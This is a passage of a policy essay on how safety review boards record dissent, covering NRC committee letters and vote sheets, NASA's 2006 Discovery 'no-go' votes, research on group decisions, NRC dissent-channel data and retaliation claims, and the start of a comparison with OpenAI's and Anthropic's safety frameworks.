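An accident board explains something that has already happened, so it can print two explanations and leave readers to choose. A board that reviews a reactor design or a shuttle launch has to end with one answer, even if its members disagree. Some boards work towards a text that all their members can accept, and some take a vote. Others advise one official, who then decides alone. NASA made shuttle launch decisions that way, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership. A board using any of these methods can record the minority view or leave it out.

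### Letters with added comments

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gives its conclusions in letters, most of them public. In January 1972 the ACRS (1972) told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that the public should receive its advice only as written reports representing "a consensus of the Committee". It was explaining its position on taking part in a public hearing about emergency cooling systems.

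The ACRS still looks for agreement but no longer depends on it. Under its *Bylaws* (2021), a member who disagreed with a letter first had to make a good-faith effort to get the main text changed. If that failed, she could add comments under her own name. Her comments were due by noon on the Wednesday after the meeting, and colleagues had until noon on Thursday to add their names. When a member succeeds in changing the text, the letter improves, but the disagreement does not appear in it. Outsiders can still follow the argument because the committee normally prepares its letters in public session.

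The ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026) retain the provision for added comments. A decision needs a majority of the members present, or of the whole membership if it is major. If the chairman strongly favours one side of a controversial item, the vice-chairman should run that part of the meeting. Members who speak to the press may disagree with the majority, but they must not reinterpret the committee's position.

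A member has a harder time if her colleagues don't want to write about her concern at all, because there is no letter to add comments to. In 2021 she could write her own report, stating at the start that the committee had declined to act, and other members could sign it. Under the 2026 rules she can still send her personal views to the Commission or the NRC's staff, but she can't use the committee's resources to prepare the technical content. She may need to do this more often now because, to comply with President Trump's 2025 order on the NRC, the committee concentrates on proposed reactors and proposed safety standards, and takes up the hazards of existing plants when the Commission directs it to. A member worried about an operating plant may have to do the engineering herself.

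### The commissioners' vote sheets

The Commission itself, which has five seats, votes mostly in writing. The NRC's *Voting* (2016), a chapter of its internal procedures, describes the steps. For every staff paper that needs a decision, each commissioner receives an electronic sheet, marks it approve, disapprove, abstain or not participating, and can attach reasons or propose changes. The Commission's Secretary then drafts a memorandum instructing the staff. Its main text contains only what a majority supports, and comments that lack a majority but don't conflict with the decision go into an attachment. The Secretary also compiles a voting record, with the tally and a copy of every sheet, which the NRC publishes "when appropriate".

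The minority's reasons are therefore filed with the majority's, in the same format. The vote sheets often record smaller differences. In the NRC's *Voting Summary* (2008) for one staff paper, all four commissioners approved the recommendation but added comments, which were included in the instructions to staff. A commissioner can also have a dissent printed with a Commission notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the other commissioners can add a reply. Feynman and Deal received no such reply from their colleagues.

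A lone vote can matter outside the agency even when it doesn't change the decision. Allison Macfarlane, then chair of the NRC, was the only commissioner to vote for more staff work on the storage of spent fuel. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the reasoning she attached to her vote, which gave critics of the decision a regulator's argument to cite. Atomic Insights' *NRC Commissioners support staff analysis on spent fuel storage*, a blog post by a supporter of nuclear power, treated the vote as a political move by a chairman at odds with a united Commission. Because her reasoning was published, readers can judge between those two views.

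Voting also needs a rule for ties. The NRC generally treats a 2–2 vote as a refusal. POGO's *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements* describes two staff proposals that failed this way within two weeks. One would have told the public more about the results of security inspections, and the other would have required plants to be able to repel a more realistic attack. A tie keeps the existing rule, which protects the public when the staff want to relax a requirement but leaves a gap open when they want to tighten one.

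When a commissioner registers a vote, the system emails it to the other offices, so later voters know how earlier ones voted. This lets commissioners answer each other's arguments, but it also means that a 4–1 vote may not reflect five independent judgements. A commissioner may also publish a vote before the others have finished voting. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2024 Commission Papers* lists a vote by Chair Christopher Hanson on factory-built micro-reactors under June 2024, eight months before the full record on that subject.

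### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

NASA used a poll differently when deciding whether to launch a shuttle. Members of the flight readiness review board said "go" or "no-go", and the person in charge could launch over a "no-go". This happened in June 2006, before Discovery's flight STS-121, when the two "no-go" answers came from the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety.

Discovery had lost a piece of foam weighing about a pound on its previous flight, in July 2005. NASA removed the long foam ramps that had shed it. This left 37 smaller lumps of foam, called ice-frost ramps, which covered the brackets that held pipes and a cable tray to the tank and kept ice from forming on them. Engineers had found that cracks could develop where thick foam lay on top of other foam, but they did not understand exactly how pieces came off. The first new design did worse in the wind tunnel than the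 old one.

The largest piece known to have come off one of these ramps in flight weighed 0.09 pounds (41 grams), while the piece that destroyed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds. But the computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds (91 grams), which could do catastrophic damage if they hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. NASA's engineers classified the hazard as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought such a strike was probable over about 100 flights. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in that category.

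Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, put the ramps at the top of his risk chart so that the decision would go to the agency's leaders. He thought a programme manager should not accept such a risk by himself. He advised the leaders to fly a limited number of times while his engineers worked on a better design. In 1986, Mulloy had not referred the O-ring problem to the agency's leaders.

The two-day review at the Kennedy Space Center ended on 17 June. Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board, and everyone was "go" except Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety and mission assurance. Spaceflight Now reported that both had said they would be "no-go" if the ramps were in the "probable/catastrophic" category.

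Board members then had to sign the Certificate of Flight Readiness, which contained the printed sentence "I concur with proceeding with this mission". *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reproduces the notes that Scolese and O'Connor wrote by hand after crossing out that sentence. Scolese's note began "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". He added that he did not intend to appeal for this mission, because the crew could shelter on the space station. O'Connor wrote "I am no go based on loss of vehicle risk" and named the ramps, but added that he would not appeal the Administrator's acceptance of the risk and that he concurred with proceeding.

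Both men distinguished losing the shuttle from losing its crew. If foam damaged the heat shield, the shuttle would still reach orbit, where the astronauts could inspect the shield. If they could not repair it, they would stay on the station. The station could support them for about 82 days, and a second shuttle, Atlantis, could launch by 21 August, 51 days after the date set for Discovery. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) issued two days after the review, they said NASA should redesign the ramps before flying, but that the crew could return safely and the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

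O'Connor told reporters that he had not appealed because the appeal would have gone to Michael Griffin, the Administrator, who had already decided the matter. A dissent at a readiness review would normally lead to another review at a higher level, but Griffin had sat through this one, heard the argument, and formally accepted the risk the day before the board signed. O'Connor also thought the ramps were "just barely" in the unacceptable range, and said that people had become more comfortable as they learned more. He had voted no partly to make sure that the highest level made the decision.

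Straight after the review, Griffin gave his reasons at a press conference, transcribed in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He did not believe the hazard was "probable". The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of its two losses. The models predicted more trouble than NASA had seen in flight, which he took as a sign that the engineers didn't yet understand the problem. NASA also had to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and a delay now would squeeze more flights into the last year or two. He admitted he did not know what he would have decided if the crew couldn't have taken refuge in the station.

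His argument from the flight record is weaker than it sounds. If the ramps destroyed one shuttle in every 100 flights, NASA would still have had about a one-in-three chance of flying 114 times without such a loss. The same rate would make a loss more likely than not over the next 100 flights, which is roughly what the engineers meant by "probable", so the record is consistent with both opinions. It also came from flights with the long foam ramps still in place, although engineers had studied whether removing them would change the conditions around the smaller ramps and expected nothing unusual.

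The refuge also had a weakness. If a ramp had crippled Discovery, Atlantis would have flown right afterward with ramps of the same design. O'Connor conceded that this would need "a big discussion". Still, a hazard of around one in 100 per flight, with a probable way out for the crew, is a different risk from launching Challenger with seals untried at that temperature and no way out.

A reporter asked Griffin how to explain to an editor that two officials had recommended against the launch but were fine with it. Griffin answered that NASA had to bring together many disciplines, and that he, unlike the two men, was paid to worry about the schedule four years ahead. He said that if everybody had to agree before a launch, NASA would not need an Administrator, only someone to "make sure that no one is unhappy". Gerstenmaier added that the engineers had disagreed among themselves, so it was wrong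 to describe the dispute as engineers against managers.

The signed certificate accurately recorded who disagreed and why, unlike the fax that Kilminster sent the night before the Challenger launch. But an official who signs "no-go" and says he won't appeal takes fairly little risk, since his dissent protects him if the shuttle is lost and has no effect on the programme if it isn't. It seems unfair to suspect O'Connor of protecting himself, because he had argued the matter in front of the one person who could rule on it. Still, a board that came to rely on such notes could collect many of them without ever changing a decision.

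Discovery launched in July and returned safely. At the rate supposed above, 99 in 100 such flights would have done so, so the flight did not show who was right. A few days before the launch, Charlie Camarda, head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center, emailed colleagues that he had been forced out of the job. He had praised colleagues for voicing doubts about the flight, according to the Associated Press' *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006). Camarda gave no specific reason for his removal and NASA would not comment, so it may not have been connected to that praise, but staff who had watched the review probably wondered whether it was.

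### How much is one objection worth?

Griffin complained about unanimity because someone will nearly always object. A hypothetical board shows how far he was right. Suppose five reviewers examine a proposal independently. Each has a 0.4 chance of spotting a serious flaw if there is one, and a 0.1 chance of objecting if the proposal is sound.

The chance that all five miss a real flaw is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%, so at least one of them objects in 92% of flawed cases. The chance that all five stay quiet about a sound proposal is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so somebody objects to 41% of sound ones. Adding up the ways in which two or more, three or more, or all five could object gives the other figures:

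| The board stops the proposal if | Flawed proposals stopped | Sound proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member objects | 92% | 41% |
| At least two object | 66% | 8% |
| A majority objects | 32% | 0.9% |
| All five object | 1% | 0.001% |

A board that gives every member a veto catches nearly every flaw but blocks two in five sound proposals. Its members would also soon come under pressure to keep quiet, as Thiokol's managers did. A board that decides by majority misses two-thirds of the flaws, and one that stopped a proposal only when every member opposed it would be nearly useless.

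The chairman may do better by counting the objectors. If one proposal in ten is flawed, the chance of a flaw is about 1.4% when nobody objects, 8% with one objector, 35% with two and 76% with three. The figure for one objector is slightly lower than the 10% the chairman started with, because the other four members looked and saw nothing. A 4–1 vote alone therefore gives him little reason to be more worried than he was before the meeting.

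He can learn much more from the objector's reasons, because he can have someone check them. Suppose a check confirms 80% of the objections to flawed proposals and mistakenly confirms 10% of the objections to sound ones. If the board records and checks every objection, and stops a proposal only when the check confirms an objection to it, it stops 74% of flawed proposals and 4% of sound ones. Both figures are better than those under the two-objector rule. The objector can force a check but cannot veto the proposal. The drawback is that the board has to check 46 of every 100 proposals, most of them sound. This is presumably why the NRC now wants to rate cases before reviewing them.

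All these figures assume that reviewers judge independently, but real reviewers seldom do. If all five rely on the same test report, they may all miss the same flaw. If they always reach the same judgment, every voting rule in the table stops 40% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, just as a single reviewer would. If they judge identically half the time and independently the other half, at least one objects in 66% of flawed cases instead of 92%, and the rule of recording and checking catches 53% instead of 74%. A majority objects to 5% of sound proposals instead of 0.9%, because a shared mistake produces several objections at once. The engineers who assessed Columbia's wing all depended on one model, so more engineers would not have helped much.

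### Facts that only one member knows

Reviewers can also all reach the wrong conclusion when each has a different piece of the evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, a study of how to combine individual judgements, gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two facts that point to guilt, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person counts two facts for guilt and one for innocence, so all three vote guilty. Had they shared what they knew, they would have counted three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

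Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In early work published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus reported that discussion often strengthens the preferences people arrive with instead of bringing out new information. In the usual experiment, a group chooses between job candidates. In an illustration from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad. Each of the three judges knows all of A's faults but only two of A's merits, a different two for each judge, and the facts about B are distributed to make him look better than he is. Every judge therefore starts out preferring B, the worse candidate. The group can find the better one only by pooling what they know, but people tend to mention and repeat the facts they all share.

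To rule out indifference and disagreement about what makes a good candidate, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each characteristic a numerical rating and paid people to choose the best candidate. The groups still found the best one less often than they would have by guessing. A later meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on what everybody already knew, so adding members to a board probably wouldn't help much.

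The experimenters gave these tasks a right answer and distributed the facts so that people would miss it. A safety board has more time and a written record, and its members know that they have different specialities. The result probably overstates how badly such a board does, but it shows that a minority view is worth most when the person who disagrees knows something the others don't. Recording her reasons, and not just her vote, preserves that information.

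A chairman can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups left to discuss freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out, and similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the crucial facts are more deeply hidden. That makes sense, because an appointed advocate can attack the reasoning he has heard but can't supply a missing fact unless he happens to hold it, whereas a member who really disagrees may be doing so because he knows it.

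Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, used more than 25 years of this research to model how a group can decide better than any of its members would have alone. They singled out how intensively the group discusses and thinks about its information, and how biased it is in doing so. A dissenter should make the group's discussion and thinking more intensive and less biased, since the others have to keep arguing and hear evidence against the option they prefer. But this only works if they hear the dissent before they decide. The ACRS's 2021 rules asked a dissenting member to show colleagues her added comments as early as possible in the deliberations. The 2026 rules still require her to try to persuade them, but the only date they set for the written comments is the Wednesday after the meeting, when the committee has already agreed on its letter.

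## How often are these channels used, and do staff trust them?

Few NRC employees formally register disagreement. Between 2010 and 2018, they filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences a year against drafts and a little over three differing professional opinions (DPOs) a year against settled positions, according to POGO. Harrison (2018) noted in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, his review of both procedures for the NRC, that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year.

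### The counts that exist

Older figures are incomplete. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a special panel's review of the agency's former two-stage procedure, reports 39 informal filings and 8 formal ones since 1994. Every formal filing had to start as an informal one, so the number of separate disputes was probably close to 39. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) reports 20 non-concurrences in the three years to March 2010. Nobody kept a complete list, so the auditors searched the agency's document system and thought they might have missed some. The NRC also reported to Congress a total of 63 DPOs since 2008.

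| Period | Procedure | Filings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | Former two-stage procedure | About 5 |
| March 2007–March 2010 | Non-concurrence | At least 7 |
| 2010–2018 | Non-concurrence | Almost 15 |
| 2010–2018 | DPO | A little over 3 |
| 2008–2025 | DPO | Between 3 and 4 |

The NRC poster *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* charts the filings by year on scales that stop at 25 non-concurrences and 10 DPOs, so there were few filings even in the busiest years.

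Calculating rates from these counts requires the size of the staff. In *Chillin' at the NRC*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2015) reports that 3,404 employees answered the inspector general's staff survey in 2009 and 2,981 answered it in 2012. If the NRC had at least 3,000 employees, 15 non-concurrences a year is at most five per thousand staff, and the rate for DPOs is about one per thousand.

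Use may since have fallen. In March 2026, Mike King gave a figure of at most ten cases a year for both procedures, compared with about 18 a year in the years to 2018. The agency has been ordered to cut staff, so the rate per employee may have fallen less.

Formal dissent is rare elsewhere too. POGO estimated that State Department staff have used the Dissent Channel five to ten times a year for most of its history. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) opened a similar channel in 2011, and the deputy administrator who helped create it could remember only one message in his time there. A later senior official recalled a handful of messages a year.

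The Department of Energy set up its own DPO programme in 2005, after studying the Columbia disaster and a near miss at a commercial nuclear plant. More than 95,000 contractor employees and 14,000 government employees can use it to raise technical concerns about safety, health or the environment. An official who wants to depart from the review panel's advice needs approval from a more senior official, which is a stronger check than the NRC's. POGO described these rules but gave no count of cases, so it is unclear from its report whether the stronger check leads to more filings.

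NASA had no central count of formal dissents when POGO asked. Nigel Packham, who managed flight safety at the Johnson Space Center, knew of at least two that had reached the Administrator. He had helped with two cases that took between four and seven months, partly because the people involved worked at different centres. NASA's centres now keep lists of dissents, so the agency could add up a total.

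NASA does have a figure for use of the anonymous safety reporting system it created after Challenger. Staff and contractors had used it at least 808 times by July 2020, or almost 25 times a year. They post a report to an outside contractor, who removes anything that identifies them before NASA's safety officials read it. The system is only loosely comparable to the dissent procedure, because it covers hazards rather than decisions, but anonymity probably explains some of the reports.

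### What a low count can mean

The number of formal dissents an agency receives doesn't show how many staff disagreed with a safety decision or how many kept quiet. Suppose that in each of two agencies 100 people a year think a safety decision is wrong. In the first, 95 settle the matter with a manager and five file a formal dissent. In the second, 20 settle the matter, 75 keep quiet because they expect trouble, and five file. Both agencies report five dissents, as does a third agency where only five people disagreed and all of them filed.

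Former senior officials told POGO that employees may rarely use the channels because they feel comfortable disagreeing informally. Many career employees told POGO they feared retaliation or thought the channels were a waste of time. Both accounts can be true in different offices of the same agency.

USAID's case shows how one might test the first explanation. The official who recalled a handful of messages a year thought employees rarely needed the channel because they could easily reach the agency's leaders. POGO pointed out that contractor staff, who outnumbered the agency's 3,500 or so direct employees, had no such access and hardly used the channel either. That weakens the explanation, although some contractors may never have heard of the channel, which the agency's website mentioned once, in a field guide to preventing mass atrocities.

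Lack of awareness explains much less at the NRC. Lochbaum reports that 82% of survey respondents knew about the dissent procedures in 2005 and 91% in 2012.

A rising count is just as hard to interpret. The NRC's recorded non-concurrences roughly doubled after 2010. Staff may have come to trust the procedure, since the agency had begun giving awards to some people who used it. They may also have had more to object to, or the agency may have started keeping better records after the auditors complained. Harrison found that NRC managers broadly agreed that the counts are hard to interpret, and he concluded that the number of filings does not measure whether the procedures work.

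### What staff told auditors and pollsters

The NRC has asked its staff about dissent for decades, and the answers have changed little. NRC reviewers reported in 1987, 1989 and 1994 that employees feared reprisals. In a 1998 survey, 31% of staff believed that the procedure for challenging settled positions worked properly.

In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 59 people who had taken part in such cases, including 27 who had filed one. Of the 21 filers who gave an opinion, 11 thought the procedure was ineffective. Only nine of the 27 believed the agency had directly addressed their issue, yet 18 said they would file again, some because they believed the issue mattered, and three said they never would. One veteran, who was not afraid for himself, had advised a newer colleague not to file because it would harm the colleague's career.

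Sixteen of the 27 believed that some form of retaliation follows a filing. Eighteen interviewees described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or a chilling effect, meaning pressure that makes people keep quiet. Eleven of the 30 concern the handling of the case, such as a late decision or a panel that skipped some issues. Thirteen concern what happened to the person, including four affected appraisals or careers, three investigations of the employee who raised the issue, and two removals from an area of expertise. The auditors did not establish what caused each event, so the accounts are better evidence that people feared retaliation than that it occurred.

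They also documented a reason to distrust the panels. One panel, whose members worked for a director who opposed the filer's view, rejected his case. A second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision.

In its reply to the audit, the NRC said that the procedure was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and should be judged by how accurately, completely and promptly it brought views to light, not by whether submitters were satisfied. That is partly fair, because a filer who is wrong ought to lose, but an employee who expects nobody to take her view seriously may never disclose it. The NRC also noted that in 1994 people who had used the procedure were more satisfied with it than people who had not, which suggests that its reputation was worse than the experience of using it.

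The 2002 panel accepted the auditors' evidence and did not run its own survey. It interviewed 19 filers, panel chairs and panel members, and found the same division of opinion. Filers complained most often that nobody told them what was happening to their case. Panel members were mostly satisfied with the procedure, although some thought its deadlines were unrealistic.

For the 2010 audit of non-concurrences, the inspector general's staff interviewed everyone they could identify and reach who had filed or handled one: 17 filers, 14 managers responsible for the disputed documents and 12 document signers. The auditors judged the procedure a valuable tool that generally worked as intended. They also found that 30 of the 43 people interviewed misunderstood their own role in the procedure, and that filers and signers disagreed about its purpose. Some filers thought it had succeeded if management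 considered their view, while some signers thought it was enough that someone had raised the view.

### The surveys and Davis-Besse

Auditors mostly interview people who have already used a channel, while staff surveys also reach those who stayed silent. In the surveys that Lochbaum read, 69% of respondents were willing to use the NRC's dissent procedures, and a steady 15% would not use the DPO programme. Nearly a fifth expected using it to damage their career, and 61% thought staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

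Lochbaum compared these figures with a survey at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio where workers discovered serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. The owner had replaced the lid by late 2003, but the NRC kept the plant shut until the following spring because the company had not yet restored a proper safety culture. In the survey, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 67% believed that management wanted to hear them. The NRC's own staff gave answers that were about as favorable, and Lochbaum objected that nobody made the NRC fix its own problem.

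The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. An employee willing to argue with her manager but not to file a formal challenge would count against the NRC but in favour of Davis-Besse. Lochbaum also concluded that 39 in 100 NRC workers do not believe they can take the truth to their superiors, but some of them may have been undecided. He gives no response rates, so his figures don't show whether fearful employees were more or less likely to answer. These objections don't weaken his point about enforcement, which depends on what the NRC demanded of the companies it regulates, not on a difference of a few percentage points.

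POGO reported that 20% of respondents to a later survey, in 2015, did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Newer figures measure general morale. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that the NRC ranked first among the best federal agencies to work for between 2007 and 2010, but 23rd of 26 medium-sized agencies in 2023. Good morale did not remove the fear, since about 15% of staff refused to consider the DPO programme in 2009, when the agency ranked first.

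### Do dissenters suffer for it?

The most alarming results come from the smallest groups. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed DPOs, every respondent reported some negative consequence, such as changed duties or exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey of people who had non-concurred, 75% said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. POGO reported both results and warned that few people had used the channels. If the 2016 survey covered only those who had filed since 2013, it reached at most about ten people. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

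The 2010 auditors tried to check such claims by comparing filers' appraisals before and after their non-concurrences. Ratings had dropped for three of the 17 filers. Nothing in the appraisals linked the lower ratings to the filings, but a manager who was punishing someone would be unlikely to write that down. The auditors also had no comparison group. If one employee in ten gets a lower rating in an ordinary year, three or more of 17 filers would get one by chance about a quarter of the time. If the NRC had tracked 75 filers, roughly five years' worth, a proportion at least that high would have occurred by chance only about 3% of the time.

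Individual cases show what staff fear. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who had filed three DPOs, wrote in the Washington Post in 2017 that managers had kept him off projects and working groups in his own speciality. He reported one of these refusals to the inspector general, who declined to investigate. Managers faced the stigma too. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's regions, filed a DPO himself and quoted senior executives as saying that "DPO's are nuclear bombs".

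Employees had reason to doubt that anyone would protect them. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC risk engineer, sent congressional offices an unclassified report on the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam. His superiors complained to the inspector general, who referred him to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutor declined the case and Criscione kept his job. He had not used a dissent procedure, but the office that investigated him also takes reprisal complaints from employees who do.

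The NRC circulated its own 100-page study of reprisal internally in January 2018. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) identifies the study's author as Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent programmes for many years and retired that month. POGO quotes her findings that the agency had handled reprisal complaints in an "ad hoc" way and that it was unclear how offices ensured managers followed the rules. The inspector general could also pass a complaint back to the managers it concerned. An NRC working group recommended a neutral fact-finding process, and by February 2020 the agency had given that job to its personnel office. POGO doubted that employees would see a personnel office as neutral, since it may have helped with the action they were complaining about.

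POGO's most detailed account of a confirmed reprisal comes from the State Department. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the Dissent Channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The department's inspector general upheld their complaint. The Secretary of State formally reprimanded Smith, but she kept her post.

### How many dissents change a decision?

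No agency that POGO studied publishes the share of dissents that lead to a change. The closest evidence for the NRC comes from the 2002 panel, which read all 47 case files to find employees who deserved recognition. It judged that 13 filers, or about 28%, had made a significant contribution. Six of them had already received adequate recognition. The panel recommended awards for two others because their filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions, and letters of commendation for the remaining five. It did not classify every outcome, so more than two filings could have changed decisions.

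On appeal the success rate was much lower, at one in 25. But an unsuccessful dissent can still lead to changes or recognition. In 2019 the executive director told an employee who had filed an appeal about reactor fuel that the agency had made, or would make, several important changes to its processes because of his challenge. POGO found that clarified policies and commendations were fairly common at the NRC. USAID's channel had at least one clear effect. After an employee used it to complain that the agency hired few Hispanic staff, managers found that requiring a master's degree screened out a disproportionate number of minority applicants, and they changed the standard.

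A favourable decision does not always lead to action. The 2000 audit described a panel that rejected a filer's technical point but found flaws in the programme he had criticised. The office director accepted the panel's recommendations, but the division director responsible for acting on them ignored them. In another case, the agency had still not decided how to implement the outcome six years after closing the file.

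### The complaint that dissent slows licensing

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from earlier reviews, interviews and written comments. Employees who had filed mainly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the officials who ruled on their cases mainly worried about how much time the procedures took. He called this difference the biggest challenge of his project.

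Lutz and Cole wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster licensing of new reactors. They drew on a closed workshop in June 2025 and separate interviews with former NRC officials and staff. Participants strongly defended the DPO programme, and a former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it. Participants also said that cases could take years and that some managers lacked the technical knowledge to settle an argument.

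The two authors recommended faster decisions, effort in proportion to an issue's importance for safety, and "off-ramps", ways to settle a case without sending it up the hierarchy. Their model was an NRC rule that lets inspectors stop pursuing a question about a plant's licence once they judge that it matters very little for safety. The inspector must write down why, and can reopen the question if new information appears. That would suit a filer who only wants her view on file, and participants had met several such filers. The weakness is that the participants were mostly former managers, the group Harrison had found most worried about time. Of the 26 former positions that Lutz and Cole list, 20 were commissioners, executives or heads of offices, regions, divisions or branches.

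They also suggested that an employee who files a DPO should confirm management's summary of the concern before the review continues. The NRC's 2023 directive already included this step, but the 2025 interim policy may not have kept it.

The complaint about slow cases is true. In 2000 the inspector general's staff found that DPOs had averaged about 200 days over the previous five years, or more than 900 when two cases that had run for five years or more were included. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, when the goal was 120. According to the NRC panel of 2002, some of the delay occurred because managers gave panel work a low priority.

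It is much harder to show that slow cases delay reactors. A company can rely on the disputed position while a DPO is open. Non-concurrences can delay documents, but there were only about 15 a year, and urgent documents could go ahead. The main drawback is probably that specialists spend time on these cases that they would otherwise spend reviewing applications. In 2018 nobody knew how much time this took, and Harrison recommended that the NRC start recording the hours spent on each case.

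### Which measures tell most?

Harrison also found that the NRC's tracking data could confirm only complaints about delay, because the agency recorded little else. He proposed tracking which filings made a positive difference.

Time to decision is the easiest measure to collect but, by itself, the least informative, because an agency can cut it to almost nothing by rejecting every dissent on the first day. Dissenters also seem to care less about speed than managers do. In 2013, when most cases took far longer than the goal, 89% of the DPO filers who answered a survey said the panel had reviewed their case in good time. A better measure is the share of dissents that the agency decided before the disputed decision took effect.

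The share of dissents that lead to a change is more informative if the agency counts reversals, corrections to the text, and promises to clarify a procedure separately. No particular share is the right one. If dissenters always won, managers would be deciding badly or waiting for a formal filing before they listened. If dissenters never won, staff would have little reason to file. The numbers are also small. With 30 DPOs, about a decade's worth, an agency with a true rate of 20% could easily observe anything from 6% to 34%. An agency should therefore publish each outcome and check a year or two later whether it made the change.

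Colleagues watch what happens to the careers of people who file dissents. A useful study would compare filers with similar staff who did not file, looking at ratings, promotions, transfers and departures over several years. A neutral office would have to do this, because publishing results for so few people could identify them and because a slow career might have other causes. Even so, a large gap would be hard to explain by other causes alone, and if there were no gap, managers could reassure nervous engineers with evidence instead of only a promise.

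Only an anonymous survey of all staff can reach the people who never filed, and it would be the most valuable measure if the questions were about events instead of attitudes. In its surveys, the NRC asked whether people would use a procedure. An agency could ask staff whether, in the past year, they thought a safety decision was wrong, whether they told anyone, what happened next and, if they kept quiet, why. Of the two imaginary agencies, the first would then find that nobody had kept quiet, and the second would find that 75 people had.

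## What do AI developers' safety frameworks provide for staff who disagree?

OpenAI and Anthropic set out in their safety frameworks who advises on a new model, who decides, what they write down and how staff can report a breach of the rules. Neither framework describes a procedure like the NRC's or NASA's, in which an employee disputes a particular judgement in writing and someone has to answer. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but this comparison covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

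A company may also have internal rules or habits that it has not published. If OpenAI's public text has no rule on minority views, this shows only that OpenAI has not publicly promised to record them. A public promise still matters because outsiders can ask whether the company kept it and staff can quote it to a manager.

### Where the thresholds leave room for argument

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three fields in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in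 the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021.

Two experts with the same test results could disagree about whether the help was meaningful, and OpenAI accepts that tests don't settle the question. Its staff run automated tests, each with a preset score at which the model may have reached the threshold. The final determination rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests were. If OpenAI determines that a model has reached High, it must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If the model has reached Critical, the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

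Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) has a threshold for models that automate AI research. It applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The second condition is hard to measure because somebody has to decide how much progress one year's models represent, what the rate would normally have been, and how much of the change came from automation rather than from extra staff or computing power.

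Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are the only reason progress hasn't slowed, because the overall rate is steady. An employee who thinks this case should count disagrees with the definition, so further testing would not settle her objection. Others may accept the definition but dispute the evidence, or accept both and oppose the release.

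### OpenAI's advisers and the chair who speaks for them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of the company, who serve for one year. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members, can reappoint them and chooses the chair.

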